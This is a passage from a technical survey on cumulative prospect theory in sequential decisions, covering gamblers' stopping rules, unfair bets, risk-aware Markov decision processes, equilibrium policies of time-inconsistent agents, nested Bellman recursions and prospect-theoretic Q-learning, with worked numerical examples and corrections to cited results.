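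We can learn little from an ill-posed model about what real investors would do, because it leaves out credit limits and the difficulty of finding anyone who could pay $100 billion.

### Which results a gambler can produce

A gambler has to produce a distribution by choosing when to stop, rather than buying it. *Optimal Stopping under Probability Distortion* (Xu and Zhou, 2013) applied the two-step method to a continuous-time model, and He and colleagues adapted it to a casino with $1 bets.

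The Skorokhod embedding problem is to find a stopping rule that produces a given distribution. If the bets are fair and there is no deadline, the gambler's winnings must average zero, because choosing when to stop cannot change the average result of fair bets. A gambler who can toss coins to help decide when to stop can produce any distribution over whole dollars that has an average of zero.

The rule has to exclude strategies that allow unlimited losses along the way. A gambler who plays until $1 ahead will eventually succeed with probability 1, so the average winnings are $1, but the gambler must be willing to go arbitrarily far into debt.

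#### A floor that rises with the maximum

The gambler can produce a target distribution with a stopping rule based on the highest winnings so far, called the running maximum. For any amount x, let A(x) be the average of the outcomes in the target distribution that are at least x. The gambler stops as soon as the running maximum is at least A(x), where x is the current winnings.

Suppose the gambler wants to lose $1 with probability 2/3, win $1 with probability 1/6 and win $3 with probability 1/6. The average of all the outcomes is 0, so A(−1) = 0 and the gambler always stops at a loss of $1. The average of the two gains is 2, so A(1) = 2 and the gambler continues past $1 on the way up but stops there after reaching $2. The gambler reaches $2 before losing $1 with probability 1/3, and from $2 is equally likely to reach $1 or $3 first. The plan therefore gives a 2/3 probability of losing $1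 and a 1/6 probability of each gain, as required.

In this example the averages are whole numbers. When they are not, the gambler tosses a biased coin at some points. The solution by He and colleagues for one gambler in a fair casino uses such a coin toss. The value exponents are 0.6 for gains and 0.8 for losses, λ is 1.05, and the weighting function is w(p) = p^0.7. The best distribution has a 62% chance of losing $1, a 33% chance of winning $1 and a 5% chance of winning more, and its score is 0.063. The gambler stops at a loss of $1 and, on first reaching a gain of $1, leaves with probability 0.27. Once the winnings have reached $2, the gambler stops if they fall back to $1, and once they have reached $5, the gambler stops if they fall back to $2.

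### Playing against a deadline

With a limited number of bets, a gambler cannot reach every distribution of gains and losses that averages zero. For example, two fair $1 bets cannot leave the gambler either $2 ahead or $2 behind with equal probability, because one bet may win and the other lose. Hu and colleagues work out exactly which distributions are possible with a given number of bets.

Their condition uses the average distance between the final winnings and a given amount x. A bet placed when the winnings are exactly x always increases the distance from x by $1. A bet placed at any other amount is equally likely to increase or reduce the distance by $1, so the average doesn't change. The average distance from x can therefore grow only through bets placed at x, and a deadline limits the number of such bets. In the example with two bets, only the first is placed at zero, so the average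 distance from zero can be at most $1, while the desired distribution requires $2.

These limits turn the casino problem into an optimization problem with 2T unknowns for T bets. The unknowns are the chances of winning at least $1, at least $2 and so on, and the corresponding chances for losses. The number of constraints also grows in proportion to T. A standard solver took 205 seconds for five bets, slower than exhaustive search, but only 350 seconds for eight and about seven hours for fifty.

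The last step recovers a plan from the distribution. For each level of winnings, the plan sets a cutoff round. The gambler continues before that round, stops after it, and may toss a coin to decide in the round itself. This plan depends only on the round and the current winnings, unlike the running-maximum rule.

The solver, MATLAB's fmincon, searches for a local optimum, which may not be the best plan overall because the weighting function makes the objective non-concave. For the six-bet casino, earlier trial and error had found a randomized strategy that scores 0.2507, and the algorithm finds one that scores 0.2575. Randomizing with coins therefore raises the score in that casino by 2.8%, compared with 0.1% under the earlier strategy.

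In a casino with ten bets, Hu and colleagues find the same two kinds of plan that Barberis found with five, in which the gambler leaves early either after losses or with a gain. For α = 0.88, d = 0.65 and λ = 2.25, they first find a plan with a positive score at 25 bets. Barberis's simple plan needs 26 bets, so it is close to the best available for deciding whether to enter.

Whether an extra bet improves a plan depends on the results of the earlier bets. Suppose a gambler making a plan learns that the casino will allow one more bet than expected. Hu and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently long game, the plan improves if the gambler tosses a suitable coin to decide whether to take the extra bet after winning every previous one. They also prove that taking it with any positive probability after losing every previous bet makes the plan worse. Seen from the start, both situations are very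 unlikely, so the weighting function magnifies both the extra dollar won and the extra dollar lost.

### Unfair bets

Real casinos offer bets that lose money on average. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, study a casino with no closing time in which the gambler wins each $1 bet with probability p below 1/2. The average result now depends on how long the gambler plays, so stopping rules no longer all have to match a fixed average.

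Hu and Zhou restore one by measuring the winnings S on a different scale. Let ρ = (1 − p)/p, which is greater than 1, and consider ρ^S. A win multiplies this quantity by ρ and a loss divides it by ρ, so its expected value after a bet is its current value times

p · ρ + (1 − p) · (1/ρ) = (1 − p) + p = 1.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. The winnings in a fair casino are a martingale, but here ρ^S is the martingale instead. The gambler can produce any distribution of final winnings that has a finite average and satisfies E[ρ^S] = 1 by applying the running-maximum rule on the new scale.

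#### Why the score is finite

The new constraint makes large wins extremely unlikely. In a fair casino, the chance of winning $99 before losing $1 is 1 in 100. With p = 0.49, it is about 1 in 1,300, and the chance of reaching a $9,999 target is practically zero. With d = 0.65 and the other parameters at their medians, the plan with the $99 target scores 0.58 in the fair casino and −1.69 in the unfair one.

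More generally, the chance of ever being n dollars ahead is ρ^(−n), which shrinks exponentially. The value of n dollars grows only like a power of n, too slowly to offset this decline even when the probability is strongly distorted. Hu and Zhou prove that the score has an upper limit for Tversky and Kahneman's functions, among others. A small disadvantage in each bet is thus enough to make an ill-posed problem well-posed.

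#### A numerical example

Hu and Zhou compare fair and unfair odds for the gambler with exponents of 0.6 and 0.8. They report that the best score drops from 0.063 at fair odds to 0.006 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.49, the gambler leaves with probability 0.58 instead of 0.27 when first ahead by $1, and after reaching $5 tolerates a fall only to $3 instead of $2. At p = 1/3, the gambler refuses to play.

The figures for p = 0.49 contain an error because the formula that spreads the gains over different amounts omits a factor of ρⁿ from a sum. The resulting distribution has E[ρ^S] slightly above 1, so no stopping rule can produce it. The gambler already refuses at p = 0.49 once the factor is restored. At p = 0.495 the gambler enters, with a score of about 0.011, and leaves on first reaching a gain of $1 with probability 0.61. The corrected results agree with Hu and Zhou's conclusion that unfair odds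 make gamblers leave earlier, but they make this gambler even more sensitive to the odds.

Whether the gambler refuses to play also depends on how they weight gains and losses. Hu and Zhou prove that the gambler always enters if the weighting exponent is smaller for gains than for losses, as in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. This is because the gambler can use a coin to make the chance of playing as small as they like. Even at p = 1/3, a plan to place a single bet with probability one in ten million has a value slightly above zero under those estimates. This contradicts Hu and Zhou's remark that this gambler stays away when p is below 0.3563, unless the gambler cannot use such coins.

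### Finite Markov decision processes

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-step method to any finite MDP in which the agent receives a single reward on reaching one of several target states, and zero if it never reaches one.

Computing the best plan under commitment builds on multi-objective reachability, a problem from software and hardware verification. The problem is to determine which combinations of probabilities an agent can achieve for reaching several sets of states. Here, each set contains the target states with the same reward, so each combination of probabilities is a distribution over outcomes.

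#### From visits to policies

After merging loops in which the agent could stay forever, one can describe a policy by y(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s. These numbers satisfy linear equations, because the agent must leave each non-final state as often as it enters it. The outcome probabilities are linear in the same numbers. The attainable distributions therefore form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, and the remaining task is to find the point in it with the highest CPT score.

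Any such point comes from a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state. The policy takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s. Brihaye and colleagues conclude that memoryless randomized policies are sufficient and show that randomization can be necessary.

In their example, the agent reaches a choice with probability 5/6 and otherwise gets nothing. The safe action pays 2, and the risky one pays 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. With the 1992 parameters, always choosing the same action scores 1.17, whichever action it is, while choosing the safe one 70% of the time scores 1.25. The attainable distributions form a line segment with the two pure choices as endpoints, and the best distribution lies between them.

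#### How hard the search is

Brihaye and colleagues' algorithm approximates the best score to any chosen precision. It divides the space of probabilities into small cubes and checks one attainable point in each cube that contains at least one. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but exponential in k, the number of different outcomes. With cubes of side 0.01, four outcomes require up to 10^8 cubes and ten require up to 10^20.

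The problem is in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It is also fixed-parameter tractable, which here means that it can be solved in polynomial time once k, the precision and the largest absolute utility are fixed. If the agent has no choices to make, computing the score takes polynomial time.

The proof assumes that the weighting functions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their slopes are bounded. Cubuktepe and Topcu (2018), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures*, point out that common weighting functions do not have this property near zero probability. Tversky and Kahneman's function w is one of them. The proof can be repaired, because a small change δ in a probability still changes this w by at most a constant times δ^d. The algorithm then needs smaller cubes, and the exponent in its running time grows from k to roughly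 k/d, but the time remains polynomial in the size of the MDP for fixed k.

#### Where the accumulated reward went

Brihaye and colleagues' agent needs only a memoryless policy because it receives its whole reward at the end and has nothing to accumulate. This is consistent with Lepel and Barakat's result, in which the agent needs to know its accumulated reward. Brihaye and colleagues state that their theory does not cover total reward collected along the way, because the final state then no longer determines the outcome.

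If the horizon is finite, adding the time and the accumulated reward to the state solves this, because each final state then determines the total reward. A memoryless policy for the enlarged problem is the kind of policy in Lepel and Barakat's result.

Brihaye and colleagues' example with two betting coupons shows why the total matters. A safe bet wins €20 with probability 0.95. A risky bet wins €50 with probability 0.51, loses €5 with probability 0.44 and otherwise changes nothing. They compare fixed combinations of bets and find that one bet of each kind is best, with a score of about 22. But an agent that takes the safe bet first, and the risky one only if the safe bet wins, scores 23.4. This agent never ends with an overall loss, because it risks €5 only after winning €20.

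Enlarging the state makes computation harder as the horizon grows, because the number of outcomes grows with it. A casino with 20 bets has 41 possible results, far too many for a grid of cubes. Hu and colleagues' method solves that problem in 29 minutes by using the structure of the casino, but it does not guarantee that the solution is the best overall. When the transition probabilities are unknown, policy-gradient training can use sampled trajectories to search for a good plan.

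### What the methods assume about commitment

All these methods score a complete plan once, at the start, and assume that the agent will carry it out. The two-period example shows how strong this assumption is. After the share price rises, the investor has $156 and the plan requires it to hold $469 of shares. If it solved the problem again then, with the same preferences and reference point, it would hold only $102. After a fall, the plan requires it to hold no shares, but it would prefer to hold $41. Like a naive gambler, it would take less risk than planned after a gain and more after a loss.

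The investor could instead keep $62.50 in cash and buy 3.6 call options, each giving the right to buy a share for $104 at the end. This produces the planned payoff without any later trading or decisions, but it commits the investor to the plan only if they cannot sell the options early.

Gamblers have fewer such devices. Bringing little cash can enforce a limit on losses, but it cannot make a gambler stay after a win, leave when the winnings fall back to a rising floor, or accept the result of a coin toss.

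The same algorithms can predict how a naive agent behaves without commitment. Hu and colleagues do this by solving the casino problem again for every round and level of winnings. The method does not work for a sophisticated agent, which can choose only among the distributions that its later decisions will allow.

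## Equilibrium policies of sophisticated agents

When the number of steps is finite, a sophisticated agent can work backward from the last step to determine which distributions its later decisions will allow. The result is an equilibrium policy, from which no self gains by deviating once.

### Working backwards with distributions

Let D_t(s, z) be the distribution of the total return for an agent that is in state s at time t, has accumulated a reward of z, and follows the equilibrium policy from then on. At the horizon, D_T(s, z) is z for certain. For each earlier combination of state, time and accumulated reward, the agent

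1. takes each available action in turn and mixes the stored distributions of the positions it may lead to, in proportion to their probabilities;
2. computes the CPT score of each mixture;
3. chooses the action with the highest score and stores its mixture as D_t(s, z).

With finitely many actions, one of them always scores highest, so at least one equilibrium exists.

A longer version of the two-flip problem with prizes of $50 and $100 illustrates the procedure. A player who reaches $100 can keep it or flip a third coin for $200 or nothing. As before, values are linear, d = 0.65, and the player can take a sure $25 instead of playing.

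| Position | Best plan from here | Best option given later choices | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Keep it (100) | Keep it (100) | Keep the $100 |
| $50 | Flip twice (58.7) | Keep it (50) | Keep the $50 |
| Start | Flip on to $200 (40.4) | Take the $25 (25) | Decline to play |

At $50, the player would like to flip twice, but it knows that it would change its mind at $100 and stop. A single flip for $100 is worth only 43.9, so it keeps the $50. At the start, the player foresees that it would stop at $50. An even chance of $50 is worth 21.9, so it takes the $25.

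#### Why one number is not enough

Suppose the sure prize after heads in the original two-flip problem is $43.88, the same as the score of flipping again at that point. An agent that had stored only this number could not tell the two options apart, even though before the first flip, planning to keep the prize scores 19.3 and planning to flip again scores 29.3.

The procedure stores whole distributions, but it only finds the best response to the choices of later selves. It does not optimize the initial score, so it is not a counterexample to what Marthe, Garivier and Vernade proved.

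#### Ties and storage

The same example has two equilibria because, after heads, the player is indifferent between flipping and keeping the $43.88. If it would flip, it enters the game, and if it would keep the money, it takes the $25 instead. The value at the earlier step is 29.3 in the first equilibrium and 25 in the second. Under expected return, the way a tie is broken at a later step could not affect the value of an earlier one.

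When two options are nearly tied, a small error can change the player's policy. The player enters and flips again if the sure prize is $43.80, but declines to play if it is $44. An algorithm that rounds its stored distributions can therefore get an early choice completely wrong even if its error in a late choice is slight.

Storage is manageable when rewards are multiples of a common unit. With 10 states, 20 steps and rewards of $0 to $10 in whole dollars, the total at the halfway point can take 101 values, and so can the amount still to come. The agent stores about 100,000 probabilities for that step (10 × 101 × 101), whereas the recursion for expected return stores 10 numbers. If rewards have no common unit, almost every history can produce a different total, and the tables can grow exponentially with the horizon.

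### Infinite horizons and continuous time

An equilibrium may not exist when there is no last step to work backwards from. Suppose a prize grows a little every day, approaching $10, and an agent that never collects it gets nothing. Today's self prefers to wait if some later self will collect the prize, and to collect it now if none will. No pattern of waiting and collecting satisfies both conditions. CPT does not cause this failure, which also affects an agent that maximizes expected reward.

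Continuous time raises a problem of definition. An investor who changes portfolio for a single instant ends with the same wealth, so no self can gain by deviating alone and every policy would count as an equilibrium. The usual remedy is a spike variation, which changes the policy over a short interval from t to t + ε. A policy π* is an equilibrium if, for every such deviation,

limsup [ J(deviation) − J(π*) ] / ε ≤ 0 as ε goes to 0

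where J is the score at time t. Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak introduced this definition in 2006 for a saving problem without risk. Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci then built a general theory on it for objectives that combine an expectation with a nonlinear function of another expectation. Mean–variance preferences are an example, and for these an agent needs to carry back only the mean and the mean square of the final outcome. CPT requires the whole distribution.

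The spike-variation test is slightly too lenient. A policy can pass even if the agent would gain ε² by deviating for a time ε, because the test divides the gain by ε, and ε²/ε goes to zero as ε does. For stopping problems, Huang and colleagues use a definition that compares the scores with and without the deviation directly, rather than dividing their difference by ε.

### Rounds of strategic reasoning

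Their method comes from *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015), which deals with discounting instead of probability weighting. One of its examples is a smoker for whom the cost of quitting grows by 65% a year. A smoker who never quits incurs the accumulated cost at death. Under hyperbolic discounting, with time measured in years, the cost of quitting in a year always seems 18% lower than the cost of quitting now, so a naive smoker never quits.

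Now suppose the smoker expects their later selves to keep behaving this way. If they wait, they will never quit and will bear the full cost at the end. If they have more than about two and a half years to live, that cost is higher than today's even after discounting, so they quit now.

Huang and colleagues express this reasoning as an operator, Θ, that turns one stopping rule into another. Given a rule τ, the agent at each level x compares stopping now with continuing for the moment and then following τ. The new rule Θτ is to

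- stop at x if stopping scores higher;
- continue at x if continuing scores higher;
- do whatever τ prescribes at x if the scores are equal.

Each application of Θ is one more round of strategic reasoning, and an equilibrium is a rule that Θ leaves unchanged.

For a one-dimensional diffusion, Huang and colleagues prove under mild conditions that repeated rounds converge to an equilibrium from any starting rule. Such a process returns to its current level immediately. So if the agent stops at x under τ, an agent that continues from x is back there at once and stops. It is therefore indifferent between stopping and continuing, and the new rule also stops at x. Each round can only add levels at which the agent stops, so the rules converge to a limit. Whether the rounds converge for more general processes is largely open.

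The same argument shows that stopping everywhere is always an equilibrium. Existence is therefore trivial, and the harder question is whether there are also equilibria in which the agent sometimes continues.

#### An example between the extremes

Huang and colleagues study an option that pays the price of an asset minus a fixed cost K, with the weighting function

w(p) = ηp² + (1 − η)p

for some η between 0 and 1. This function is convex, so the agent is pessimistic. Take K = $100 and η = 1/2, and let the price follow a geometric Brownian motion (a diffusion with random percentage changes) without a trend. Its expected value stays constant, but the price itself almost surely dwindles to zero in the long run. From a price x, it reaches a higher target b with probability x/b.

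At a price of $200, exercising the option pays $100. The best plan is to wait for $400, which has a value of w(1/2) · 300 = 112.5. If the price rises to $250, the best target falls to $333, and at $300 the agent prefers to exercise immediately. The naive agent therefore exercises at $300 instead of waiting for $400 as planned.

| Exercise when the price reaches | Score at a price of $200 | Equilibrium? |
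|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100.0 | Yes |
| $250 | 108.0 | Yes |
| $300 | 111.1 | Yes |
| $400 | 112.5 | No |

Every threshold up to $300 is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. The naive agent's threshold is the best of them at every price, and one round of reasoning leaves it unchanged. A sophisticated agent that starts with the $400 target does worse. It realizes that it would exercise at any price between $267 and $400, so one round lowers its threshold to $267. This is also an equilibrium, so further reasoning will not raise the threshold to $300. Huang and Nguyen-Huu point out that in their own model, too, the equilibrium an agent reaches depends on the rule it starts with.

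Under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, the naive agent never exercises this option. If it reasons for one round, it sees that waiting forever will leave it with nothing, so it exercises as soon as the option is worth anything.

### Why a sophisticated agent may never start

Ebert and Strack obtain an equally extreme result in *Never, Ever Getting Started*. For the parameter values that experiments support, a sophisticated CPT agent never gambles or buys shares, no matter how high the expected gain. Ebert lists it as a 2016 working paper, and *Mathematical Finance* has since published it online.

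The plan that kept Ebert and Strack's naive agent in the market, to sell after a trendless price falls by 1 cent or rises by 19, shows the reason. It scores 0.46 at the start. After a rise of 18 cents, however, what remains is a 95% chance of one more cent and a 5% chance of losing 19. This gamble is left-skewed, meaning that it has a small chance of a large loss. Holding on scores

19 · w(0.95) − 2.25 · w(0.05) = 15.4

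and selling scores 18, so the agent sells.

The same is true at every gain above about 4.7 cents. At the start, the agent therefore has to evaluate a plan to sell at −1 or +4.7 cents. This plan is much less skewed and scores −0.35, so after two rounds of reasoning the agent does not start.

Moving the thresholds does not help. Just below any upper threshold, the chance q of falling to the lower one first is small, but the agent overweights it. Under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, the weight on that fall shrinks only like q^0.65, while the remaining gain shrinks in proportion to q, so the risk always outweighs the gain close enough to the upper threshold. An upward trend makes q smaller but does not change this comparison, so high expected returns do not make the plan work either.

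#### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues identify three assumptions: the agent overweights small probabilities of large losses arbitrarily strongly, its value function is strictly increasing, and it can use only rules with two fixed thresholds.

They argue that if the payoff has a maximum, naive and sophisticated agents will both wait for it. This is correct for the naive agent, but their own formula contradicts it for the sophisticated one. Suppose the asset in the option example pays its price, up to a cap of $100. At $90, the sophisticated agent values waiting for the cap at 100 · w(0.9) = 74.5, which is less than the $90 from selling, so the agent sells. Further rounds lower the selling threshold towards zero, and the agent again sells immediately.

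The restriction to two thresholds matters more. Many traders use a trailing stop, a rule to sell when the price has fallen a set distance below its highest level so far. Under a two-threshold rule, the remaining gamble becomes left-skewed near the upper threshold, but a trailing stop has no upper threshold. Suppose that an agent with linear values is more than $1 ahead, the price has no trend, and the trailing distance is $1. Whenever the price reaches a new high, the agent values holding on at about $0.18 more than selling, and it also prefers holding on at every price between that high and the selling point. No self wants to deviate, so the rule is an equilibrium in which the agent stays in the market. An agent at its reference point would want to start following this rule only if λ were below about 1.8, so the median student in the 1992 experiment would not.

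Being able to wait forever can also prevent the unravelling. If the asset's expected growth rate is at least half the variance of its returns (2% a year for a volatility of 20%), the price is certain to reach any higher target eventually. An agent with no deadline or stop-loss then faces no bad outcome as the price nears the target. Huang and colleagues note that their problem is time consistent in this case.

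### How much a sophisticated investor holds

In *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time*, Hu, Jin and Zhou (2020) study an investor who can continuously adjust the amount invested until a fixed date, rather than only hold an asset or sell all of it. The investor has rank-dependent utility, which includes probability weighting but no reference point, and the utility function is concave. The market is complete.

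One way to find an equilibrium policy is to guess the form of the investor's final wealth and test it with a spike variation, which adds an amount k to the holdings for a short time. To first order in the length of that time, the change in the investor's cumulative prospect theory value is a quadratic function of k. For no k to increase this value, the coefficient of k must be zero and the coefficient of k² must not be positive. The first condition gives a differential equation, and the second gives an inequality.

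The investor behaves like an expected-utility investor in a different market if the equation has a positive solution, the inequality holds, and the investor can afford the resulting wealth. The market price of risk (expected excess return divided by volatility) in that market is the actual one multiplied by a factor m(t), which depends on the weighting function and the actual market but not on the utility function.

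#### An investor who holds half as much

In Hu, Jin and Zhou's main example, w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p)/√2), where N is the standard normal distribution function. This weighting function overweights both tails equally, and the factor m is 1/2 at all times. Suppose a share has an expected excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, and utility is 1 − exp(−x/100,000), with x in dollars. An expected-utility investor holds $150,000 of shares, and the sophisticated investor holds $75,000.

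The investor halves every position because this weighting turns a normal distribution into one with the same mean and twice the variance.

Weighting does not always reduce exposure. Hu, Jin and Zhou prove that m(t) is below 1 exactly when the function

H(x) = E[ w′(N(ξ + x)) ], with ξ a standard normal variable

is increasing at a point x that measures the risk the investor will still take before the end. Raising x shifts the average towards the slope of w near 1, which determines the weight of the worst outcomes. A strictly convex w always satisfies the condition. For an inverse-S-shaped w, the result depends on the balance between fear of the worst outcomes and hope for the best.

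#### When weighting does not fade

Hu, Jin and Zhou's existence theorem covers Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting function only if d rises to 1 quickly enough as the final date approaches, so that the weighting gradually disappears. They cite evidence that probability weighting varies over time, but a fixed d of 0.65 does not meet the condition.

With a fixed d, the investor may hold nothing. At d = 0.65, the function gives bad outcomes more weight than equally likely good ones, which lowers the score of a normally distributed gain by about 0.2 standard deviations. Over a year, the share above has an expected excess return of 6% and the weighting subtracts 3.9%, so an investor with linear utility who had to hold it for the whole year would buy. As the holding period shortens, the standard deviation shrinks much more slowly than the expected gain, so over one trading day the weighting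 subtracts 0.25% from an expected gain of 0.024%.

An investor who can trade every day therefore holds no shares on the last day. The day before, the investor knows this, so faces another one-day gamble and refuses it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the investor never buys, even though holding for the year would score above zero. Being able to reconsider every day prevents the investment, as in Ebert and Strack's theorem, but here without loss aversion or thresholds.

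### Equilibria that leave every self worse off

Since an equilibrium only rules out deviations by one self at a time, all selves might do better by changing together. Zhang's example of this is a problem without risk. At each moment s between 0 and 1, the agent chooses a number α(s) between −1 and 1. Its cost from time t onwards is

J(t) = ∫ c(s) · α(s) · A(s) ds, with s running from t to 1

where A(s) is the sum (integral) of the choices still to come after s. The factor c(s) alternates between 1 and 6 over stretches that become ever shorter towards the end.

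If A is positive, the current self lowers its cost by choosing −1, and if A is negative, by choosing 1. Both choices push the total towards zero, and the only equilibrium is to choose zero throughout, at no cost. The agent can do better by choosing 1 while c is 1, and −1 during the stretches, one third as long, in which c is 6. A then stays positive, and the cost falls more when c is 6 than it rises when c is 1. The cost is −1/32 measured from the start, and negative measured from any later moment before the end. Each self that has to choose 1 could lower its cost by choosing −1 instead, but if they all did so, the advantage over the equilibrium would disappear.

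This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but without the mutual distrust that might lead two prisoners to accept a bad equilibrium. Zhang proposes that a good strategy should be both time consistent and Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy is at least as good for every self and better for some, but leaves open how to define such a strategy in general.

When there are several equilibria, the agent can choose the best one. In the option example, the $300 threshold is at least as good as every lower threshold at every price. At a price of $200, an agent that exercises immediately would need an extra $11.11 to be as well off as under the $300 threshold. Huang and colleagues leave open whether such a best equilibrium exists for other weighting functions. Zhang's problem has only one equilibrium, so the agent cannot do better by choosing a different one.

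Another reply is to change the criterion that later selves use, as in Shapiro and Li's construction. Zhang notes that whether this is appropriate depends on the agent's preferences. If a CPT agent's later selves do apply the same functions to the new probabilities, changing their criterion would misdescribe what they want.

In discrete time, the last self always does what is best for itself, so no other plan can make it better off. Zhang points out that all the earlier selves may still gain from another plan. The longer coin game comes close to this. If the player flipped whenever possible, the score would rise from 25 to 40.4 at the start and from 50 to 58.7 after the first win. Only the player who has reached $100 would lose, by exchanging a sure 100 for a gamble worth 87.8. The plan would then depend on that player alone, who could no longer gain from it.

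## Applying prospect theory at every step

A nested agent avoids changes of plan by applying CPT at each step to the gamble immediately ahead, not once to the whole return.

### The nested recursion

The usual version takes the Bellman recursion and puts the CPT score in place of the expectation:

V_T(s) = 0

V_t(s) = max over actions a of CPT( R + V_{t+1}(s′) )

Lin (2013), in *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, works out when this recursion finds an optimal policy. Unlike the nested agent defined earlier, Lin's agent passes back CPT scores instead of certainty equivalents and ignores money already won. The two versions agree if the value function is linear and no reward is negative.

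The resulting plan is time consistent because V_t(s) depends only on what can still happen, so on reaching state s the agent compares the same actions by the same scores as it did when planning. The plan is also optimal by the agent's own measure. Raising the value of a possible next state never lowers the CPT score of the gamble, so choosing the best action in every later state gives the agent the best gamble now.

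Lin's proof for a finite horizon needs only the monotonicity just described, not convexity. Convexity also does not guarantee time consistency when an objective applies to the whole return. The average of the worst outcomes is a convex risk measure, but Shapiro and Li point out that it produces time-inconsistent policies when an agent applies it once to the total. Prashanth and Fu (2018), however, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the failure of the usual Bellman methods under CPT to its lack of convexity.

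### When the recursion works

With a finite horizon, Lin requires that action sets be compact, that rewards be bounded, and that both rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough with the action. A problem with finitely many states and actions always meets these conditions. The optimal policy may have to randomize, as it does under whole-return CPT.

In one of Lin's examples, a poor person can take a job or start a business. In the last period, the job brings a total reward of 3. The business brings 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 1. Lin uses linear values and the weighting function w(p) = exp(−0.5 · (−ln p)^0.9), which gives the 0.001 chance a weight of 0.058. The job scores 3 and the business 6.74, but tossing a biased coin that selects the business with probability 0.85 scores 7.12. If the coin selects the job, the person would rather toss again. The recursion therefore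 guarantees that choices are consistent from one step to the next, but the person may still not want to take the action the coin selects.

#### Discounting

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor β, the agent scores R + βV(s′). Lin proves that the recursion has a unique solution if rewards are bounded and all have the same sign. The proof shows that the recursion is a contraction, meaning that if two guesses at the state values differ by at most ε, one round of the recursion brings them within βε of each other. This holds for linear values because the decision weights add up to 1, so adding ε to every prize adds ε to the score.

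Loss aversion can prevent the recursion from converging. Suppose an agent must pay $1 at every step, with a discount factor β = 0.9 and a loss-aversion coefficient λ = 2.25. Successive rounds of the recursion give −2.25, −6.81 and −16.03, and the values continue to fall without limit because each round multiplies the later losses by another 2.25. For a stream of sure losses, the recursion converges only if βλ is below 1, which here requires β to be below about 0.44.

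#### Problems that end at a random time

Lin also considers undiscounted problems that must eventually end, such as those spanning a patient's remaining life. If the expected time to the end is bounded across all policies, and several rounds of the recursion together form a contraction, some optimal policy uses the same action probabilities whenever it returns to a state.

Lin argues that continuous, non-decreasing weighting functions always satisfy the contraction condition, but this is not true when gains and losses mix. Consider a game that ends with probability 0.01 in each round and otherwise wins or loses $1 with equal probability. With linear values and w(p) = √p for both gains and losses, the recursion has three solutions for the value of playing: 0, about 82 and about −82. When the value V is between −1 and 1, one round turns it into

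√0.495 · (1 + V) − √0.495 · (1 − V) = 1.41 · V

so any small error grows. A computation that starts at zero stays there, while one that starts at one cent ends up at $82.

### A reference point at every step

Lin's transplant example shows how much the reference point matters in a nested calculation. Each month, a sick patient can wait or have a transplant. A patient who waits lives another month but dies with probability 0.00118 before the next decision. The transplant succeeds with probability 0.908 and otherwise kills the patient. After a success, the patient lives another 610 months on average, or 702 when Lin weights the monthly survival probabilities by w(p) = √p. (Lin chose the data for illustration, not from medical records.)

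An agent that maximizes expected life always waits, because waiting gives 847 months on average and the transplant gives 554. Lin's CPT agent waits with probability 0.868 and otherwise chooses the transplant. Lin takes this as evidence that CPT naturally produces randomized policies.

The agent randomizes because of how Lin sets the reference point. At every step, Lin subtracts the average outcome from each possible outcome and never adds it back, so waiting is worth only 104, which is a surplus over an average. The next round of the recursion compares this 104 with the 702 months of a successful transplant, which is a full length of life. The transplant then looks like a lottery prize, and the agent chooses it with a small probability. With a reference point of zero, waiting is worth 1,694 and the agent always waits.

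Even with the reference point fixed at zero, applying the value function at every step distorts sure outcomes, because each application transforms the result of the previous one. Under the 1992 value function, a sure $100 at the end of five steps is worth 57.5 one step before the end, but only 11 at the start. A sure loss of $100 is worth −276 at the start. The loss counts 24 times as much as the gain, instead of the 2.25 times that a single application gives, although neither involves any risk or discounting.

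Carrying back certainty equivalents avoids this problem, since the certainty equivalent of a sure $100 is $100 at every step. Lin avoids part of it by using linear values in the examples. Lin's general definition excludes the exponent 0.88 because it requires the score to double when every prize doubles.

### Learning nested values from experience

The recursion requires known transition probabilities. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, does without them by estimating Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

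Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

where η is a small learning rate and γ is the discount factor.

#### A distorted future value

*Prospect-theoretic Q-learning* (Borkar and Chandak, 2021) replaces max_b Q(s′, b) with u(max_b Q(s′, b)), where u is an S-shaped function that is steepest around a reference point. It also adds noise, mainly to make the mathematics tractable. The update has no probability weighting, which would be hard to include because a single observed next state has no rank among the possible outcomes.

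If the slope of u is below 1/γ everywhere, the update is a contraction on average and the estimates converge to a single solution. Borkar and Chandak study the case where u is steeper than this in the middle. They approximate the algorithm by a differential equation in which raising one estimate never pushes another down. Such a system converges to an equilibrium from almost any starting point rather than cycling, but it may have several equilibria. The highest and lowest are normally stable, and any equilibrium whose values all lie well inside the steep region is unstable.

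For example, suppose there is one state and one action, which always pays 1. With γ = 0.9, the undistorted value is 10. Let u(x) = 10x⁴/(x⁴ + 5⁴). The equation Q = 1 + 0.9 · u(Q) has solutions at about 1.0, 4.4 and 9.3. An agent whose first estimate is 4 ends up at 1.0, and one that starts at 5 ends up at 9.3, even if both have the same experience. If they could also leave with a final payment of 4, the first would leave and the second would stay. The initial estimates, which designers usually treat as arbitrary, would then permanently determine behaviour.

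Other forms of prospect-based learning avoid multiple solutions by imposing stronger conditions. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that Q-learning converges with probability one for a class of prospect-style value functions when rewards are bounded.
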